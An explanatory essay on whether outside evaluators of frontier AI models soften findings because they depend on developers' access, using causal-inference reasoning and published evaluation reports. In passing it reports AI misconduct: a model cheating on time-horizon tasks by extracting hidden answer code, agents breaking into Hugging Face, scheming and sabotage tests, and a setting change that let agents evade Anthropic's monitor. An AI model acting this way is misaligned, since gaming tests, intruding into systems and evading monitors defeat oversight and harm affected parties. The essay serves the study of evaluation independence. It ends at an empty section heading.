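# Why self-censorship by AI evaluators is hard to prove

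## Who tests frontier AI models, and on what terms

In third-party evaluation, outside nonprofits, government institutes and commercial firms test the most capable AI models, known as frontier models, or review the safety claims of developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The evaluators look for dangerous abilities, such as helping people make biological weapons or break into computer systems, and for signs that a model deceives the people who run it.

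Outside testing of frontier models took shape around 2023 and still depends mostly on developers' consent. Anyone can test a released model, but to test an unreleased one, an evaluator needs access, which consists of whatever the developer chooses to provide: model versions, reasoning traces (the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers), staff, documents and time. The developer can offer less next time, or nothing. Critics suspect that this reliance on a developer's goodwill, called access dependence, leads to self-censorship, in which an evaluator softens or omits a finding for fear of losing access or the relationship. Assessing that suspicion requires knowing who the evaluators are and what they have agreed to.

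### The evaluators, their access and their money

METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is a nonprofit that measures how much work a model can do on its own. It has tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in partnership with the companies since 2023. Its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* also lists a few reports on other developers' models, done without company involvement. Apollo Research specialises in studying scheming, in which a model covertly works against its overseers. Its *Scheming research* includes an assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for strategic deception and sabotage. SecureBio, another nonprofit, covers biological risk.

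Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test frontier models under voluntary agreements. In 2025 CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user, and combined them into an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI published this account itself in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). Commercial evaluators range from small specialists such as EquiStamp to Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture.

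Outside testers' access to models varies considerably. For o3, OpenAI gave them early checkpoints (versions saved during training) as well as the final launch candidates, according to its answers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025). For GPT-5, some testers also got versions with fewer safety measures, and several could read the reasoning traces, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Evaluators sometimes have only the developer's word. When METR assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it relied on OpenAI's assurance that, among other things, nobody had artificially suppressed the model's abilities, and it told readers that it had not verified this. Some testers complained in July 2026 that they were getting days to test models where they used to get weeks, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for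 danger can't keep up*.

OpenAI offers to compensate all its outside assessors, either with direct payment or with credit towards the cost of running its models. It says that payment never depends on the result and that some assessors decline it. METR, which is funded by donations, takes no payment for its evaluations. It does accept free access and tokens (the units of text by which developers meter the use of a model), which it uses for its own research and engineering as well as for the evaluations. So even the most financially independent evaluator gets something of value from the companies it reports on. Faculty is at the other end of that range. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years, and Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent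 evaluation.

### Confidentiality, redaction and approval

Three kinds of contract terms limit what an evaluator can publish. Confidentiality terms, usually in a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), forbid the evaluator from sharing what it learns. Redaction rights let the developer remove particular passages from a report, such as a number or a system's name. Approval rights are the most restrictive, because the evaluator cannot publish any of the report until the developer agrees.

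In November 2025, OpenAI published excerpts from its agreements with evaluators. The excerpts define "Confidential Information" to include unreleased models and their outputs, the evaluator's own work product, and the terms of the agreement itself. Evaluators may use their work for research and academic publication, provided that they first submit it to OpenAI "for review and approval in writing." The restrictions expire after two years for information other than trade secrets, and researchers may publish non-commercial results obtained from a version that OpenAI has released to the public. In practice, OpenAI has the most control over information that outsiders could never find out for themselves, such as how it trained a model or what the model did inside the company.

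Developers have reasons for such terms that are unrelated to hiding risk, since some details would help attackers or competitors. But a person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters in October 2026 that the facts a company considers most valuable can be the same ones a reader needs to judge the danger.

### How the terms changed, 2023 to 2026

METR's first pilots, on GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude in 2023, were entirely under NDA. METR had no right or duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it asked people not to say it had "audited" either model.

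By August 2025, when METR reported on GPT-5, evaluators were publishing their own detailed reports, but OpenAI had to approve them. OpenAI lists the GPT-5 report among the works published after it reviewed them for confidentiality and accuracy. METR's reports on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 and on GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 both open with a notice that OpenAI's communications and legal team required review and approval of the post.

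In a footnote to the June report, METR explains that it had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check for confidential material and leave conclusions about risk alone. METR says it changed no conclusion, takeaway or tone in response to the review. It adds that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that rested on non-public information, so the public should not rely on the evaluation as formal oversight. The contract can settle what OpenAI was entitled to do, but readers have only METR's word for what OpenAI and METR actually did.

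METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, had different terms. Several companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, with raw reasoning traces, and a large amount of non-public information. METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company approved which of its non-public information METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report, which the companies could not veto.

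Meanwhile, some evaluators began working inside developers, usually in their offices, with roughly the access of an employee. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) dates the first case of such embedded evaluation to March 2026, when a METR researcher spent three weeks attacking the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. That summer, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, investigated an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

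Evaluators with deeper access were not always freer to publish. Between 21 July and 11 August 2026, the same two nonprofits reviewed OpenAI's monitoring system from the inside and OpenAI received a 61-page report. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the public got a broad summary that OpenAI could redact, and the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions, though they could in some earlier work.

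On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedded evaluators who could publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman of OpenAI also promised evaluators employee-like access, and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" within days. Evaluators responded on 18 September with an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), in which more than a hundred signatories asked for full editorial control and for funding that would continue after an unflattering report. They also asked that redactions be time-limited and made only to protect interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property.

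The terms discussed in the negotiations that followed were less generous than the pledges. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish, out of concern for trade secrets. One of them said the companies were also discussing whether to have staff watch the embedded teams and whether to bar an evaluator embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. By 8 October Anthropic's position had apparently softened. The sources are anonymous, and Anthropic objected that the description did not fit all of its discussions. But its own account confirmed that it offers different terms to different evaluators. It lets those it has worked with before control their methods, their conclusions and what they publish, but reserves the right to comment on and approve reports from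 new firms while the two sides get to know each other.

That became a published scheme a week later, on 15 October, when Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun work with employee-like access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may dispute in public. The top tier has similar publication rights and employee-like access, and METR's six people are its only members. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed beforehand. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal the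 redacted material.

SecureBio is in the lowest tier even though it had already published a pilot review of an earlier Anthropic risk report. Anthropic has said it will consider widening SecureBio's access and publication rights once the current review is done.

OpenAI told Reuters in October that it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports, that its standard practice is to redact confidential information, and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions. This is hard to reconcile with the contract language of November 2025, which requires written approval, and with the summer's monitoring review, in which the evaluators could not disclose redactions on their own. The policy may have changed in the autumn, or OpenAI may still require approval of anything confidential without seeking it for the full text.

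On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms from Apollo's announcement, under which a team of six will spend four months at OpenAI and publish two reports. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It cannot publish what it learns in conversation with employees unless it establishes the point independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report the refusal. The other agreements differ. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers but will also publish some findings.

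Critics thought this fell well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees at all and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to staff not on the approved list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

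### Why critics expect self-censorship, and what evaluators answer

Critics of the current arrangements focus on incentives. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers largely control what gets tested, who tests it, who pays and what is made public, so independent evaluation depends on the goodwill of a few companies. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know, explicitly or implicitly, that their privileged access comes at a cost. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that because companies give access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side." A few laws may change this dependence on goodwill. Illinois, for example, will require yearly outside audits of large developers from 2028.

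Neither described a finding that anyone had softened. Chan was explaining that evaluators put up with short testing windows and limited access because they have little bargaining power. An evaluator could be too timid to demand another week of testing and still report frankly on the week it had. The tiers at Anthropic make the worry more concrete, since an evaluator at the bottom knows that the company reviewing its draft will also decide on its promotion. Every evaluator in that position has a motive to soften its findings, including those that resist it.

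Evaluators reply that they have stronger motives to be candid. Commercial evaluators have a reputation to protect, and Marc Warner, Faculty's chief executive, told Reuters that evaluators are only useful if people can trust what they report. Nonprofits cite their mission. METR calls accurate and impartial assessment its highest priority, has a conflict-of-interest policy, and promises to disclose in its reports any conflicts it cannot remove. Its conduct offers some support for these claims, since it warned readers not to treat its GPT-5.6 Sol report as formal oversight, which it would have had little reason to volunteer if it were trying to please OpenAI.

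Reputation, however, only deters evaluators from softening their reports if readers would eventually find out. If readers can't tell a softened report from a frank one, an evaluator can lose access by being frank but is unlikely to lose readers by softening its findings. Commitment to the mission isn't a simple safeguard either, because someone who sincerely believes that outside testing reduces catastrophic risk has a principled reason to preserve access. In their own letter, the evaluators ask for protection from retaliation over unflattering conclusions, so the signatories evidently want to be able to publish such conclusions and think that doing so could harm them.

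### Why a finding may be missing

When a report lacks a finding that a critic expected, at least three explanations are available, and only one of them is self-censorship.

Suppose a tester sees a model hide its intentions in several runs and believes the result is sound, but moves it from the summary to an appendix because talks about access to the next model begin on Monday. The developer didn't ask for this, so it is self-censorship. Whether it counts as self-censorship depends on the tester's reason, which the published report doesn't show. Real cases are usually less clear. METR and Redwood have said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents influenced their judgement calls on the Hugging Face report. That is a worry about the practice in general more than about their own next contract.

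Redaction is removal at the developer's demand. OpenAI struck non-public information from the same Hugging Face report, so OpenAI is responsible for whatever readers lost. Responsibility is harder to assign when the evaluator has a right to object. METR may now publicly challenge Anthropic's redactions, so if it ever thinks one is unjustified and says nothing to avoid conflict, it will be responsible for its silence even though Anthropic removed the text. Agreed limits on scope are another case. METR and Redwood accepted in advance that the public would see only a broad summary of the monitoring review, so a critic who compares the summary with the 61 pages will find omissions that result from that agreement, regardless of how anyone felt about a particular finding.

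The remaining explanation is honest caution, which can look the most like softening from outside. METR tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task (in hours of skilled human work) that a model completes half the time. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Counting those attempts as failures gave about 11 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR published all three figures and explained why it did not treat any of them as a robust measurement, though a suspicious reader might still think it was avoiding an alarming number.

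## Stating the charge so that it can be tested

METR's three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol are a softened finding only if METR would have published something more alarming had it not relied on OpenAI for future access. If it would have published the same figures and warnings anyway, it was being cautious. A critic who alleges self-censorship is therefore claiming that the evaluator would have published a different report on the same evidence had it not depended on the developer. Until the critic describes that report, the charge is too vague to test.

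### Two versions of one report

Statisticians have a notation for such comparisons. Rubin (1974) used it in *Estimating Causal Effects of Treatments in Randomized and Nonrandomized Studies* to work out what randomisation adds to a study. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, explains that each unit under study, such as a patient or a field, has two potential responses, one it would give under the treatment and one under the control. The causal effect is the difference between them. Nobody can observe both responses on the same unit, which Holland called the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. In one of his examples, a fourth-grader spends a year on a new arithmetic programme, and we can never know what that child would have scored after the same year on the standard one.

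In the charge against evaluators, the unit is one report by one evaluator on one model. The treatment is access dependence, which takes the value 1 if the evaluator depends on the developer and 0 if it does not. The other symbols are:

- e, the evidence that the evaluator holds when testing ends, including results, transcripts, interviews and documents
- R(1, e), the severity of the report that the evaluator publishes on that evidence while it depends on the developer
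- R(0, e), the severity of the counterfactual report, on the same evidence but without the dependence

Softening is R(0, e) − R(1, e).

Measuring severity requires a scale fixed in advance, such as one from 0 for a report that raises no concern to 10 for one that describes grave danger. Scorers have to consider wording and placement as well as numbers, since moving a result to an appendix makes a report milder without altering the result. A positive difference means that dependence made the report milder, and zero means that it had no effect. A negative difference means that dependence made the report harsher, which can happen when an evaluator anxious to prove its independence overstates what it found. Ordinary caution doesn't affect the difference, since a cautious evaluator would be just as cautious in both versions. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) calls the average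 of this quantity, with the sign reversed, a controlled direct effect, meaning the effect of a treatment when an intermediate variable, here the evidence, stays fixed.

A severe report may still have been softened. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR said it did not think Anthropic's risk report adequately supported its conclusion, and it criticised the sample size and framing of a survey that Anthropic had cited. This is good evidence that METR will criticise a company whose cooperation it needs, but it does not show that R(0, e) equals R(1, e), because an independent METR might have been harsher. Severity does limit the size of the effect, since a report that scores 8 out of 10 for severity cannot have lost more than 2 points to softening.

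The critic also has to say what the 0 stands for. Holland argues that only something that could in principle be a treatment in an experiment can be a cause, so it cannot stand for "being a different kind of organisation". It could mean that the law guarantees the evaluator the same access for the next five years, whatever it publishes, with its staff, methods and contract the same in both versions. If the contract differed, R(0, e) − R(1, e) would include the effect of the developer's redactions. Fear of a lawsuit is a separate cause that a guarantee of access would not remove, and Charnock and colleagues note that it too can lead evaluators to narrow their tests or soften their conclusions.

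Dependence is also a matter of degree, so the values 1 and 0 are a simplification. A member of Redwood Research who posts on the forum LessWrong as Buck wrote that losing official relationships with developers would be "a bummer but by no means an existential threat" to Redwood. By this account, Redwood is nearer to 0 than an organisation that could not do its work without developers.

A critic may be accusing one report or evaluators in general. Holland describes a dispute between the statisticians Ronald Fisher and Jerzy Neyman over a similar ambiguity in farm experiments. Fisher wanted to test whether a treatment made no difference to any plot, while Neyman wanted to test whether it made no difference on average across the field. If half of all evaluators softened their reports by 2 points and the other half overstated theirs by 2, the average effect would be zero, although dependence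 had distorted every report. A critic who showed that evaluators soften their reports by 1 point on average would not have shown that a particular evaluator softened its report.

### Where softening can enter

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that assessors may feel implicit pressure to avoid "findings or disclosures that could jeopardize continued access." An evaluator can avoid a finding by never learning it, or avoid a disclosure by leaving out something it knows. It can also soften its interpretation of the results or its draft report. How much evidence the self-censorship leaves depends mostly on how late in the process it happens.

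Softening at publication leaves the clearest evidence, because the evaluator has usually already told the developer more than it tells the public. Anyone with both the private and public reports can list the omissions, but the list will mix the evaluator's own choices with redactions and agreed limits on scope. The evaluator's choices also affect which redactions are made. METR said in its Frontier Risk Report that it had "a relatively high bar" for objecting to redactions because it needed good working relationships. It had also let companies withdraw from the exercise without the public being told.

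While drafting, an evaluator can change "shows" to "may suggest", or put an alarming result after five reassuring ones. Earlier drafts and the comments on them record these changes, but outsiders rarely see them. Some softening happens before drafting begins. METR said that it sometimes left out an unflattering claim because the claim was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its core assessment. An evaluator with nothing to lose might also drop a weak claim, so such an omission could leave R(0, e) and R(1, e) equal.

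An evaluator has more room in how it interprets results. When reporting on GPT-5.6 Sol, an evaluator that wanted to please the developer could have published only the lowest of the three time horizons and defended its way of counting the cheating runs as the strict one. An outsider would have to rescore the transcripts to catch this, which many reports do not allow. Buck uses the term "evidence-laundering", not as an insult, for reports whose conclusions rest on facts they do not state. Readers of such a report cannot check the facts or the interpretation.

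A test that an evaluator never runs leaves no trace. Suppose an evaluator could test whether a model sabotages code it writes for users, but expects a bad result and spends the week on something else. This produces no transcript, score or deleted paragraph, and the developer has nothing to redact. An investigator with every draft and email would find a frank account of the tests that did take place. The gap becomes visible only if the evaluator listed its tests beforehand or ran the missing test on other models, and even then a shortage of time would explain it as well as self-censorship would.

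The formula for softening misses this case too, because e is the evidence that the evaluator ended up with. If e* is the evidence that it would have gathered with the same access and nothing to fear, the full effect of dependence is

R(0, e*) − R(1, e) = [R(0, e*) − R(0, e)] + [R(0, e) − R(1, e)].

The first bracket is the severity lost because the evaluator tested less, and the second is the severity lost because it reported its findings less frankly. Accounting researchers make much the same distinction. Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, in *Measuring Audit Quality*, cite a 1981 definition of audit quality as the joint probability that an auditor discovers a breach in a client's accounting system and reports it. An auditor who discovers 60 of 100 breaches and reports them all publishes as many as one who discovers 80 and reports three-quarters of them. Only the second auditor has held anything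 back, but a reader who counts published breaches can't tell the two apart.

### Why "no access" is the wrong comparison

It is tempting to compare evaluators who have access with outsiders who have none and therefore, supposedly, nothing to lose. But access changes what an evaluator knows as well as what it has to fear. If e_in is the insider's evidence and e_out the outsider's, the gap between their reports is

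R(0, e_out) − R(1, e_in) = [R(0, e_in) − R(1, e_in)] + [R(0, e_out) − R(0, e_in)].

The first bracket is softening, and the second is the effect of seeing different evidence. Suppose an insider's evidence justifies an 8 but it publishes a 6, while an outsider sees less and honestly publishes a 5. The gap is −1, so the insider looks tougher even though it softened its report by 2 points, because the missing evidence lowered the outsider's score by 3.

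Outside evaluators miss some problems. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites research suggesting that tests confined to a model's outputs detect too few risks. Charnock and colleagues describe an example from METR's work inside Anthropic, a flaw in the company's monitoring of its own AI agents. Changing a single setting relabelled an agent's traffic, and the monitor then ignored it entirely. METR said that some of the flaws it found would have been "highly non-obvious" without technical knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

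Limited evidence can also make an outsider harsher. According to Buck, AI Lab Watch, which rates developers on safety, at first gave Google a poor rating for security because the company had disclosed little about it. If an insider had found good security there and said so, that verdict would have looked softened to a critic who compared the two, even if the insider had been frank.

Outsiders also depend on developers. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out that researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats. Even someone who tests a released model through an ordinary account can lose that account.

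A better comparison is between access that the developer can withdraw and the same access when it is guaranteed. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) deals with a similar problem in a trial of giving up smoking. A cigarette delivers nicotine along with everything else in tobacco, so comparing people who smoke with people who quit cannot separate the two effects. The paper considers a cigarette without nicotine, which splits smoking into two components that a researcher could in principle vary one at a time. *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness* (2026) describes the effect of nicotine in this setup as the difference it makes while the other ingredients stay fixed. Guaranteed access is like the nicotine-free cigarette because the evaluator would see everything it sees now but could not lose that access.

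The effects of access on an evaluator may be hard to separate. An evaluator who has lunch with a developer's engineers for a month learns how the systems work, but also finds it awkward to criticise those engineers in public. Charnock and colleagues list both close relationships with staff and the hope of future work as reasons why evaluators might soften findings. A guarantee of continued access would remove the fear of losing it, but evaluators would still find it awkward to criticise people they know.

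### Four stand-ins for the missing report

Since nobody has the counterfactual report, an investigator has to use another report in its place. Holland describes two general approaches. One is to treat different units, or the same unit at different times, as interchangeable. The other is to average over many units. Both rely on assumptions that usually cannot be tested. Each of the four obvious substitutes fails for a different reason.

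An evaluator's earlier draft is the closest match for the report it would have written without dependence, because the author, the model and most of the evidence are the same. The comparison works if the evaluator wrote the draft freely and if fear explains every later change that made the report milder. Either condition can fail. An evaluator that expects the developer to read the draft may soften it from the start, in which case the draft and the final report will agree and the investigator will find nothing. First drafts also contain mistakes, and correcting an exaggeration looks the same as softening. The evidence can change between versions too. During the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI allowed two extra visits so that the evaluators could address limitations in earlier versions of their report.

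The evaluator's reports on other developers show how severe it is when it has less to lose. They can stand in for the report it would have written about this developer under the same conditions only if the models would deserve the same score on equally good evidence and the evaluator does not depend on the other developers. The first condition is a version of what Holland calls unit homogeneity. But models and safeguards differ, and an evaluator that works with one large developer usually works with several. Even a harsh report on a company with which it has no relationship might alarm its partners. Evaluators may also discourage such comparisons. METR said that it tried not to invite salient comparisons between companies in the Frontier Risk Report, so that report is a poor source for checking whether METR treated one company more gently than another.

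Comparing a report with another evaluator's report on the same model removes the differences between models. But the investigator has to assume that both evaluators had the same evidence, equal skill and the same standard for severity, and that the other evaluator was independent. Two evaluators rarely test the same thing in the same way. SecureBio and METR, for instance, look for different dangers and have different access at Anthropic. They may also differ in elicitation, the effort and tools they use to bring out what a model can do. If two evaluators both depend on the developer and each softens its findings by 2 points, the comparison will show no difference.

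Comparing an evaluator's reports from before, during and after its period of dependence keeps the organisation the same. The comparison relies on what Holland calls temporal stability, meaning that the response does not depend on when it is measured, and causal transience, meaning that earlier exposure leaves no lasting effect. Frontier models improve from one release to the next, so even a candid evaluator should become more alarmed over time, which could hide softening that began in the same period. An evaluator that hopes for an invitation has a reason to be agreeable before it arrives, and one that has lost its access may be resentful or still have friends at the company. Dependence and access also usually begin together, so the evaluator's evidence changes at the same time as its incentive.

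### An example in which the stand-ins disagree

Suppose an evaluator called Alder depends on a developer called Northgate and publishes a report on one of Northgate's models. Readers score the report's severity at 4 out of 10. A former employee leaks an earlier draft that scores 6. Critics treat the draft as the missing report and conclude that Alder softened its findings by 6 − 4 = 2 points. Alder's defenders instead use its report on a model from Southmere, a company it has never worked with, which scored 3. By that comparison, the softening is 3 − 4 = −1, so Alder was if anything harder on Northgate.

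Both calculations are correct, and at least two different histories fit all three reports.

| | Alder softened | Alder corrected a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked draft on Northgate | 6 | 6 |
| Published report on Northgate | 4 | 4 |
| Published report on Southmere | 3 | 3 |
| Counterfactual report on Northgate | 6 | 4 |
| True softening | 2 | 0 |

In one history, the draft was Alder's honest view, and Alder's managers toned it down before talks about the next contract. Southmere's model scored lower because it was safer, so the defenders' comparison is off by 3 points. In the other history, Alder's draft described several runs as sabotage, but staff later discovered that a broken test environment had caused them. Alder would have made the same correction even if it had never needed Northgate, so the critics are off by 2 points. The defenders are still off by 1 point because Southmere's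 model was slightly safer than Northgate's.

Averaging the two estimates gives 0.5, which is wrong in both histories. The investigator needs to know why the score fell from 6 to 4. A record showing that staff repaired the test environment and repeated the runs before editing the text would answer most of that question, but the Southmere report is irrelevant to it.

Collecting more reports does not remove the difficulty. Suppose that reports by independent evaluators average 6 and reports by dependent ones average 4. This gap, which Holland calls a prima facie causal effect, equals the average softening among the dependent evaluators plus any difference in what the two groups would have said if all of them had been independent. That difference is probably not zero. Charnock and colleagues warn that developers who decide case by case whether to have a review may be more willing when they expect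 a favourable one. Dependent evaluators would then see safer models on average. If their reports would have averaged 4.5 even without the dependence, 1.5 points of the gap come from the choice of models and only 0.5 from softening.

Random assignment would remove the difference between the groups, apart from chance. But developers choose whom to admit and when, so a larger sample gathered the same way would make the estimate more precise without removing the bias.

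## Reading the paper trail: drafts, redactions, admissions and testimony

An investigator of the Alder case would want a record of why the score fell from 6 to 4. For real evaluators, the closest substitutes are their own remarks about how they worked, lists of what developers cut, successive versions of a review, and testimony from people involved. It makes sense to start with these sources, since most are public and can be read in days. But many come from METR, which describes its process in unusual detail, so they reveal more about METR than about evaluators in general.

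### METR's two admissions

METR has twice acknowledged in writing that its relationships with developers affected its work. It first did so in a note to the Frontier Risk Report, where it wrote that its need for good relationships with companies influenced the design of the exercise and smaller judgement calls, such as which redactions to contest. It also said it had sometimes left out an unflattering claim on the grounds that it was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to the main assessment. METR stood by its claims and conclusions "even in light of these considerations."

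A commenter on the post summarised this as METR leaving out unflattering claims to preserve its relationships. METR gave a different reason. It said it dropped the claims because they were weak and marginal, and an editor with no ties to any company might drop them too. Still, the commenter had some grounds, because METR mentioned the omissions in a paragraph about working relationships and would have had little reason to do so if the two were unrelated.

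The passage most likely means that METR left out weak claims generally and was quicker to do so when they were unflattering. The note doesn't mention flattering claims, so we can't tell whether METR held them to the same standard. If it kept flattering claims that were equally weak and marginal, its report was milder than an independent METR's would have been.

The second admission appears in a footnote to the Hugging Face report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR wrote that the worry about deterring future invitations affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. It again stood by its work, but vouched only for its "substantive claims and conclusions about the questions in scope." That does not cover emphasis or tone, which METR said elsewhere in the report it had edited, along with structure and clarity,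 after feedback from OpenAI. In its reports on GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, by contrast, METR said that OpenAI's review had not affected the tone. Readers of the Hugging Face report therefore know that the tone changed, but not whether the edits removed exaggeration or softened fair criticism.

These statements are good evidence that relationships influenced METR, which had little reason to invent an embarrassing fact about itself. The influence probably made the reports milder overall, since worrying about deterring invitations gives an evaluator little reason to be harsher. But a critic who cites the footnote to argue that a particular paragraph was softened still needs that paragraph's earlier wording. The admissions also don't show how large the effect was. "Judgment calls" could mean changing a few adjectives or reordering a whole section, so the softening might be 0.1 or 2 points on the ten-point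 severity scale.

METR's assurance that it stands by its conclusions is weaker evidence than the admissions, because an evaluator that had softened a conclusion would probably write the same thing. The assurance does make being caught more damaging. If a leaked draft showed that METR had toned down a conclusion to please a company, it would reveal a false statement as well as an omission.

Admissions are a poor way to compare evaluators. An evaluator that felt more pressure than METR but wrote nothing about it would look more independent. Critics who treat each admission as a confession of wrongdoing also give other evaluators a reason to keep quiet.

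### What a redaction summary statement covers

METR now puts a redaction summary statement at the top of many reports to disclose whether the developer removed anything important to METR's conclusions. In the statement for the Hugging Face report, METR said OpenAI had removed nothing "important to our conclusions" beyond what the text pointed out. METR and OpenAI first tried to agree on language describing each redaction in the text. METR then used the statement to disclose whether any important redactions remained undescribed because the two could not agree on the wording.

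A reader who finds such a statement knows that the evaluator had a chance to complain about the developer's cuts. But METR decides what counts as important, which it called a subjective judgement in the Frontier Risk Report. Companies removed several details that supported METR's key claims in that report, and METR did not mention the removals because it did not consider them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. Importance also depends on which conclusions the evaluator chose to draw. If a developer removed evidence for an alarming conclusion that the evaluator had already decided not to draw, the evaluator could truthfully say that nothing important to its conclusions was missing.

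The statement covers only what the developer removed, which is its main limit for an investigator of self-censorship. An evaluator that deleted its worst finding before the developer saw the draft could still truthfully say that the developer removed nothing.

METR's statement about redactions was most useful, and least reassuring, in November 2026, when it published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR said so at the top of the report and included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some of the redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked METR to remove.

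Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He said the material was commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about.

METR's headline finding was that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, Anthropic's redactions limited how METR could present more detailed estimates, and members of METR's team disagreed. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives METR's interval as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. An evaluator could settle on 2 from such a range out of either caution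 or timidity. Heavy redaction makes self-censorship harder to detect because an outsider would need to see the evidence behind the range to know which it was, and Anthropic had removed much of that evidence.

### Comparing private and public versions

METR's private report to OpenAI on the Hugging Face incident contained over 100 raw extracts from the agents' reasoning traces. OpenAI allowed thirty in the public version, citing intellectual property, so at least 70 did not appear in their original form. METR paraphrased some of these, marked the paraphrases with curly brackets, and noted where it was unsure what the original meant. Counting every missing extract as a suppressed finding would therefore overstate the loss, and would also blame METR for a limit that OpenAI set.

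If METR chose which extracts to print in full, the limit gave it an opportunity to self-censor by using its thirty on the milder ones and paraphrasing the rest. An investigator with the private report could test this by having people score every extract for severity without knowing which had been printed in full. If the ones printed in full scored much lower on average, the choice would need an explanation. The explanation might be innocent, since an alarming extract may also contain more technical detail that OpenAI wanted to protect.

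Earlier private versions of the same report are less useful than they seem, because METR learned more between versions. On its two extra visits to OpenAI, the team asked how the company had built the datasets and then received a more complete set of transcripts. METR first thought a recurring label in the agents' messages was the name of a project phase, and learned only on its third visit that it was one agent's name. Anyone comparing the first private report with the published one would find differences like these mixed with any softening.

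The public has a list of what METR cut from its August 2025 report on GPT-5, but not the removed text. Lucas Sato, who works at METR, gave the list in a LessWrong comment. METR removed details and specific language about the assurances it had sought from OpenAI (its "assurance checklist"), some longer extracts from reasoning traces, and some context about an interim report it had shared with OpenAI on 1 August. Sato said that none of the cuts affected METR's conclusions or tone, and that such a review was reasonable for a public document that METR did not intend as formal oversight.

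None of the items on Sato's list is a finding about what GPT-5 could do, which gives some support to his account. The third matters more to an investigator than to an ordinary reader, because an interim report is a private version of the findings, and the missing context might have shown whether METR's view changed after OpenAI read it. That context may have held nothing of interest, but a cut that takes away nothing readers need to know about GPT-5 can still remove evidence about how METR wrote the report.

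Developers have private versions too, which an evaluator with access can compare with the public ones. In August 2026 Anthropic said in a public risk report that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version put the central estimate of the speedup just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the overall speedup exceeded 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". Brinsa is a commentator working from METR's reports, so an investigator should check the figures against the originals. If they are right, METR used its access to publish a criticism that no outsider could have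 made, and any softening was Anthropic's.

### Criticism that evaluators published anyway

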